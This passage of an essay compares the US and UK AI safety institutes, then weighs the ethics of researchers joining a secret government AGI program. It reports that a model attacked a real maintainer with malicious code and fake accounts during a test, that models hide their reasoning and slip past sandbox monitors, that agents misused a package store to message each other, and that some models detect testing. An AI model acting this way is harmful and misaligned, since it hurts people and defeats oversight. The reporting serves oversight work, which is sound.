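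Anthropic then built a new filter that it said blocked the reported bypass in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong." If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards whose supposed weakness had helped to justify the shutdown. But CAISI could not publish its report, so the public knows the testers' opinion only through Anthropic, the company that most wanted a favorable result.

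The testers may have helped get the model restored, or they may have confirmed a decision that the Treasury secretary had already pushed through. No public evidence shows which, and it is similarly unclear how much the center's other work that summer mattered. Reuters reported that the center had a role in the framework for testing models before release, and Transformer had heard that the role would be "crucial." But The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* noted that the White House had left CAISI off the list for "Gold Eagle," its new clearinghouse for software weaknesses and for access to some advanced models.

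The clearest sign of continued technical work came in October, when NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. It also defines a near-miss, so that companies can learn from failures that stopped just short of harm.

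Companies should discard computing setups after one use, limit communication between agents to the intended channels, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes. They should also watch for ways a model might copy its own weights. After an incident, they should notify the government and share information with the public. Several of these practices would have helped in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents turned a shared store of software packages into a message board.

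These are the concerns of people who take loss of control seriously, and the document carries the NSA's name as well as the center's. Evidently, safety researchers in government could still get such ideas into official guidance four months after the halt. On November 24 the center then released a draft on measuring "uplift," how much a model helps someone do a task, and invited public comments until February 22, 2027 (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

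Since June, the center's researchers have published methods, advice and findings about Chinese models, but their findings about American models have mostly stayed inside the government. Sandia's engineers likewise made more progress on rules for future weapons than on weapons already in service.

### What British researchers could publish

Geoffrey Irving joined Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2024 because he expected to have more impact there than at a company. The institute has no power to block a model. Companies give it access voluntarily, and some were slow to do so in its first months. Its staff are civil servants, and they do not publish everything. In its first results, in May 2024, the institute identified the models it had tested by color rather than by name.

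By 2026 the institute was naming models and reporting results that were awkward for everyone involved, including itself. In July it ran a hacking test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says nobody was harmed.

In October UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in which its researchers replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. To check whether it had attacked because it thought the target was part of the test, they told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but it attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also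 said more often that someone was testing them, so part of the improvement may not be real. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

The institute investigated its own accident, which is a weakness because readers have to trust its account of the harm. But the institute, a government body, let its staff describe publicly how their own test got out of control, and it named the company whose goodwill they need for the next test.

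In December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. The institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what the reasoning shows when asked to. In another test, researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than older ones. The report concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

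This is a warning that a common safety measure is becoming less effective, and it includes no secret technique. An insider in a classified program might reach the same conclusion from better evidence but be unable to tell anyone outside.

UK AISI's findings also seem to get more use than CAISI's. According to Transformer, when OpenAI and Anthropic released the models that caused trouble in Washington that summer, their published safety documents listed several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CAISI, since companies might leave out findings that officials want kept quiet. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

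### The two institutes compared

| | CAISI / CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, often with safeguards weakened or removed | Voluntary; includes tests with safeguards off |
| Authority | Cannot block a release; other officials made the main decisions of June 2026 | Cannot block a release; close ties to the prime minister's office and the cyber agency |
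| Publication | Model reports halted in June 2026; guidance and some reports on Chinese models continued | Named American models in 2026 and described its own failed test |
| Security of post | One director removed after four days, the next gone in three months; Christiano still on staff in July 2026 | No comparable removals reported; an interim director took over in September 2025 |

The institutes have similar access and equally little formal authority, so these factors can't explain why their staff fared so differently. A change of ruling party alone can't explain it either. Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and the British institute survived with a new name and more emphasis on security.

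Money explains part of the gap in output. Transformer estimated that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, but it counted only CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer also counted $5 million from a loan. Both estimates imply that UK AISI spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. CAISI could have found more weaknesses with a bigger budget, but the money would not have kept Burns in his job or reversed an instruction from the White House.

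Hostility to Anthropic probably explains Burns's removal, but it doesn't explain why the government would keep the framework from the public. The timing suggests the reason was the security agencies' interest in AI. The Trump administration let CAISI publish evaluations for about a year after renaming it, and stopped the reports only when models had become good enough at hacking to matter to those agencies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #75*, cites reports that some officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to control national security work on AI.

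Britain's institute kept publishing about the same generation of models, which was easier because the models belonged to American companies. A British report that Claude had attacked a software project embarrassed Anthropic and the institute, but it didn't reveal British secrets or weaken a British weapon. If Britain built AGI itself, the institute's staff would be reporting on their own employer's most valuable possession, and they might lose their freedom to publish.

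The two institutes show that government employees can publish unwelcome findings about powerful AI, and that a government can take this freedom away with an instruction, without passing a law or dismissing the researchers. The American case is closer to what a recruit to an American AGI program would face, since the same security agencies would probably be involved and secrecy would matter at least as much. Two cases are too few to establish which of the institutes' differences in money, politics, location and ownership of the models mattered most, or how often governments treat safety researchers badly, especially as the American trouble is only months old.

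Congress could make the center harder to sideline. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft of a larger bill would authorize $100 million and create licensed auditors for AI companies, but the companies would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under the smaller bill the center could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more." A law could also require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time, which would have prevented the June halt.

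The center's unpublished evaluations would show much more about its influence. DW reported that officials restricted Anthropic's models, brought them back, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Those decisions and the evaluations presumably have dates. If the evaluations came first and officials changed their plans after reading them, the researchers who stayed achieved more than outsiders can see. The new Congress could ask for both sets of dates in January without asking for the test results.

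## Whether refusing changes anything, and who is responsible

If a safety researcher turns down a job in a government AGI program, the only effect may be that someone else takes it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described this problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where he argued against utilitarianism and J. J. C. Smart defended it.

Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. Poor health limits the jobs George can do, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will exist whether or not George works there. He also knows that the job will otherwise go to a man without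 scruples, who would probably push the research along faster.

Benton writes that many of the safety staff he knows at AI companies already see a similar choice: stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

### What George should do

Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and utilitarians are consequentialists who measure the results in happiness. On either view George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

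Williams objected that these theories make the answer look obvious. They hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which leaves no room for the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does." George may have built his life around commitments that include opposing these weapons. Williams thought it absurd to demand that George set such a commitment aside because another man's zeal had changed which choice has the best consequences. George's actions would then no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

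Williams thought refusing can be wrong. In his second case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposed Jim probably should. He gave no rule for telling the cases apart, but suggested it may matter whether the people at risk are real and present. An AGI program falls between the two cases. Its possible victims include everyone alive, but nobody knows whether the disaster would happen or whether one researcher could prevent it.

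A consequentialist could try to reach Williams's answer by counting George's guilt or the example he would set. Williams rejected the first argument because the guilt would be irrational if taking the job were best, and the second because George is too obscure to influence anyone. The second objection does not apply to a famous safety researcher, whom dozens of younger ones might follow into a program.

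In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George, but thinks few real cases are like his. He argues that someone who refuses to work for an oil company because they care about the climate is making a mistake if taking the job would do more for the climate, and that integrity then requires them to revise their commitment not to work there. His example is Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving.

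Engels did good with his wages, and George would help by being slow at his job, but a safety researcher would help by doing the work well. Someone whose deepest commitment is to protecting people from AI could therefore join without betraying it, but joining would betray a deepest commitment that nobody should build AGI, even if it did more good than harm.

### How far someone else would do the same

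MacAskill explains replaceability with the example of Sophie, a graduate who could take a charity job and save ten lives a week. If she turns it down, the charity will hire the next candidate, who would save nine. Taking the job therefore saves one additional life a week. By this reasoning, an engineer at an oil company is responsible only for emissions beyond those a replacement would have caused.

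MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be much more complex than this. The next candidate may be much less able, or may be less cautious, which managers in a hurry might prefer. There may also be no next candidate, because a classified program could hire only people who can get a clearance, and few of those with the right skills may want to work in secret.

80,000 Hours, the career advice group MacAskill co-founded, helped popularize the idea and later qualified it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that readers who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. It suggests asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A recruiter for a classified program might refuse to discuss other candidates, but could perhaps say how long the post had been empty.

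Hiring one person also changes where others work. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. Suppose Ana joins the program in a post that Ben would have filled. Ben stays at the nonprofit where he tests models, so it does not hire Carla, who goes to a company instead. The chain continues until somebody enters the field or leaves it. Outside research has lost Ana but kept Ben, so it has lost less than Ana's absence suggests.

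Being hard to replace is a reason to join only if the work makes the program safer. An irreplaceable engineer whose work speeds up training has an unusually good reason to refuse.

### Contributing to a wrong without wanting it

Comparing Ana with Ben shows what difference she makes, but not whether she would share responsibility for what the program did. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. Those who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, because the wrong is partly their own act.

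People are complicit only if they act voluntarily and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing to something wrong. They do not have to want it to happen. The philosopher Christopher Kutz defined complicity by the intention to take part, but Lepora and Goodin think this confuses participating with contributing. On their account, a researcher who joined only to stop a model from escaping could still be complicit if the program used that model in an unjust war. People are more to blame if they share the wrongdoer's purpose, but having good intentions does not clear them of blame.

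The factors below make a contribution worse. The examples from an AGI program are not Lepora and Goodin's.

| Factor | What makes the contribution worse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | The wrong would probably not happen without it | Only this researcher can make the model reliable enough to use as a weapon |
| Proximity | Few later choices stand between it and the wrong | Approving a release, compared with designing an early test |
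| Irreversibility | Nobody can undo its effects | Connecting a model to outside networks |
| Timing | Excusing a past wrong encourages the next one | Defending a reckless release while managers plan another |
| Planning role | The person helped to make the plan | Choosing the model's targets, compared with following instructions |
| Responsiveness | The person adjusts their work to help the plan succeed | Finding a way around a safeguard that delays an attack |
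| Shared purpose | The person wants what the wrongdoer wants | Joining to help one country dominate the others |

Blame also rises with the badness of the wrong itself, and with how freely and knowingly the person acted.

Lepora and Goodin's account of centrality weakens the excuse that someone else would have done the work. They describe a firing squad whose four marksmen all hit the victim's heart at once. The victim would have died even if one marksman had not fired, but each still contributed, because the other three guns might have jammed. Similarly, Ana's replacement might have failed the background check. Her contribution becomes less central as a replacement becomes more certain, but its centrality rarely falls to zero.

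Lepora and Goodin's account of planning creates a problem for researchers who want to join early and help write the rules. They compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job to someone else's specification, and argue that both are complicit but the planner's role is worse. This criticism might not apply to a researcher who writes only the rules for stopping a training run, but it probably would apply to one who helps write the rules for using the model in war.

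Taking part may be the best choice available even when it makes someone complicit. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid agencies fed and treated refugees in camps controlled by the militias that had carried out the killing. The militias diverted supplies and hid behind the civilians. If the agencies had left, they would have abandoned people in extreme distress. Lepora and Goodin judge that the agencies were complicit, but that medical help during the worst of the cholera epidemic was worth it. They think that in other cases the harm of strengthening the militias would outweigh the help, and agencies should stay away.

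Someone who is complicit has something to answer for, and their answer affects how much blame they deserve. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies this to doctors whose clinics push unproven fertility treatments. Such a doctor could challenge the practice, reduce their own part in it, or at least admit their part and justify it while raising concerns. A researcher in a classified program would find the last option difficult because of secrecy.

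All of this assumes the program does something wrong. People who think a lawful, well-run AGI program would be justified will see nothing to be complicit in. People can also work for an organization they think does more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world but is less sure than he would like to be. He says that question does not decide whether he should work there, as long as his own work does good.

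### A calculation with invented numbers

The value of one researcher joining is the safety they would add beyond what a replacement would, minus the extra speed and legitimacy they would give the program and the outside work they would give up.

Suppose Ana and her friend David both estimate these amounts for Ana. All the numbers are invented. One point is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

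| | Ana's estimate | David's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Ana would add in the job | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the program would find a replacement | 60% | 90% |
| Safety the replacement would add | 35 | 40 |
| Safety gained over the replacement | 50 − (0.6 × 35) = 29 | 50 − (0.9 × 40) = 14 |
| Extra speed | −6 | −6 |
| Extra legitimacy | −5 | −5 |
| Outside work forgone | −10 | −10 |
| **Value of joining** | **+8** | **−7** |

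Ana and David agree about Ana's abilities, the harm she might do and the value of her current job. They disagree only about her replacement, and both could have good reasons. Ana may know how few people with her skills could get a clearance, and David may know how quickly the government can clear people when a president insists.

Small changes in the estimates could reverse Ana's own answer. It turns negative if the chance of a replacement is above 83 percent, if her outside work is worth more than 18 points, or if she would add less than 42 points of safety in the job. She could fall below 42 if exhaustion, or growing comfortable with the risks her colleagues take, made her a sixth less useful.

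The power to stop a training run adds less to the value of joining if it comes with the post than if only Ana would obtain it. Suppose it would make Ana or any replacement 60 percent more useful. On David's figures, Ana would then add 80 points, but a replacement's expected contribution would also rise, from 36 to 57.6. Joining would be worth only 1.4 points. If Ana obtained the power as a condition of joining, and the replacement would not have asked for it, joining would be worth 23 points.

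William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years, distrusts decisions based only on expected consequences, because people may be wrong about the world and their thinking may be corrupt. He suggests that before anyone imposes a serious risk on others, the benefits should be perhaps ten times the downsides, and that 1.1 times is not enough. Ana expects 29 points of benefit and 21 of downside, a ratio of about 1.4. Saunders was writing about dangerous decisions by AI developers, and turning down a job can also leave other people at greater risk, so his standard does not fully apply to her choice. But it is a good reason not to base the decision on her net score of +8 alone.

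The table also leaves out complicity. Ana could add it as another drawback, or she could agree with Williams that a commitment to avoid complicity does not belong in a tally of pros and cons.

### Dividing the field

If every safety researcher followed Ana's reasoning at once, her numbers would be wrong. She valued her outside work at 10 points on the assumption that many others were doing similar work. If most of them joined the program, the work of the few left outside would become much more valuable.

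The same applies inside the program. Suppose each insider has a 10 percent chance of noticing a hidden fault, independently of the others. The first insider raises the chance that somebody notices it from zero to 10 percent. The tenth adds about 4 percentage points, and the hundredth about 0.0003. The first few would also decide which tests to run and get to know the officials who call for advice.

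In practice, the benefit of each additional safety researcher inside the program would probably fall more slowly. Need-to-know rules might keep the first ten away from the compartment with the fault, so a large program could need several in each compartment. A program can also easily turn a lone objector into a token dissenter, so a second researcher who can repeat the test and get the same result may add more than the first did.

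These considerations favor sending some researchers in and keeping others out. Carlsmith takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI safety. Researchers who work together may come to think alike and hesitate to criticize their employer, and the field suffers more if Anthropic goes wrong. He joined anyway, accepting that he was adding to the problem. The problem would be worse in a secret program, because its staff could not easily correct outsiders' mistakes or learn about their own.

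Many safety researchers could not get an American security clearance because they are not citizens, so skilled people would remain outside the program even if every eligible American joined. Eligible Americans would therefore be harder to replace inside the program than outside it, which gives them a modest reason to join. That reason would be weaker if outside groups depended on a few Americans to testify before Congress.

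Critics and insiders can make each other more effective. Critics can publicly ask for evidence that a program has tested for a particular danger, which gives an insider who wants to run the test a reason managers will understand. Insiders can lend credibility to a warning from someone who has left, as Jacob Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic did for his. Independent groups such as METR give unhappy insiders somewhere else to work, which makes their threats to resign more believable.

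Insiders and outsiders can also hinder each other. Saunders first planned to leave OpenAI quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who thought it worth staying. Critics who call every insider a collaborator may alienate the people best placed to help them.

### Bargaining together

A group of researchers can be harder to replace than any one of its members. Suppose a program needs 30 safety researchers and 40 qualified people could get clearances. The program can still fill every post after ten refusals, but each further refusal leaves a post empty. If twenty people refused separately, ten posts would be empty, even though each person could have said before deciding that one refusal would change nothing.

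Bengio criticizes the habit of treating everyone else's choices as fixed. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. If enough people reason that way, they help keep the race going.

Instead of refusing, a group could use its numbers to demand terms, such as tests by outsiders and the power to pause training. Officials who wanted the work done would rather grant these terms than run the program with a third of the posts empty. Like the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the demand would have little effect if the program could manage without the signers, so the group would have more influence if it included engineers who train the models.

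Officials would probably try to divide such a group by offering its best-known members good jobs, or by announcing an emergency. Members could make this harder by agreeing that nobody signs a contract until a set number have received the same terms. They would need to bargain before joining the program, since federal law bars government employees from striking. The AI companies could not easily bargain for them because, as Benton points out, companies that agreed together to restrain themselves would currently risk antitrust liability.

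OpenAI's draft rules for dangerous models did not specify whether the company would release a model it had rated a critical risk. Saunders and several colleagues persuaded OpenAI to promise to withhold models in the two highest risk categories unless it could reduce the danger. But the chief executive kept the final decision on whether a model was safe enough and could overrule the advisory group, so the staff had no power to enforce the promise.

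Scientists on the Manhattan Project acted together too late to bargain. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan until Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them. Dozens of project scientists signed, but the petition never reached Truman. By the time they signed, the bomb was ready, and the government no longer needed their labor to use it.

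### Joining early or waiting

Early decisions can be very hard to reverse. Lepora and Goodin think the definitely essential contribution to the militias' abuses in the Rwandan refugee camps was the organizers' initial failure to separate fighters from civilians. Once everyone had settled in, separating them was practically impossible. An AGI program's first staff might likewise decide who can see test results and who can stop a run, and later recruits would have to work within those rules.

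But early recruits know least about what they are joining. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program is equally likely to turn out well run or badly run. Joining at the start is worth 20 points if the program is well run and −16 if it is badly run, for an average of 2. A researcher who waits a year, and joins only if the program is well run, might have half as much influence. Waiting would then be worth 10 points if the program is well run and 0 if it is not, for an average of 5, which makes it the better choice on these numbers.

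The result changes if people who join early can influence how the program turns out. If a group could raise the chance of a well-run program to 70 percent, joining at the start would be worth 9.2 points to each member. One person could rarely raise the chance that much, so joining early makes more sense for people who join together.

An easy exit also favors joining early. If a researcher could leave a badly run program after doing only 4 points of harm, joining at the original even odds would be worth 8 points. Written exit conditions can help with this, and Saunders lists warning signs that could serve as conditions, including leaders who withhold important information, isolate staff from power or fail to correct bad decisions. He thinks leaving is usually the safest response. Carlsmith plans to keep his spending low enough that he can afford to leave Anthropic. Leaving a classified program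 would be only a partial exit, because the researcher would still be bound to secrecy for life.

Waiting has a similar weakness, because a researcher who spent a year outside a classified program might learn little about how it was run. A group could partly solve this by sending a few members in first on short contracts, while the others stayed in their jobs and kept their offers open. If several of them left when their contracts ended, the others would have good reason not to join, even if secrecy rules kept those who left from explaining why.
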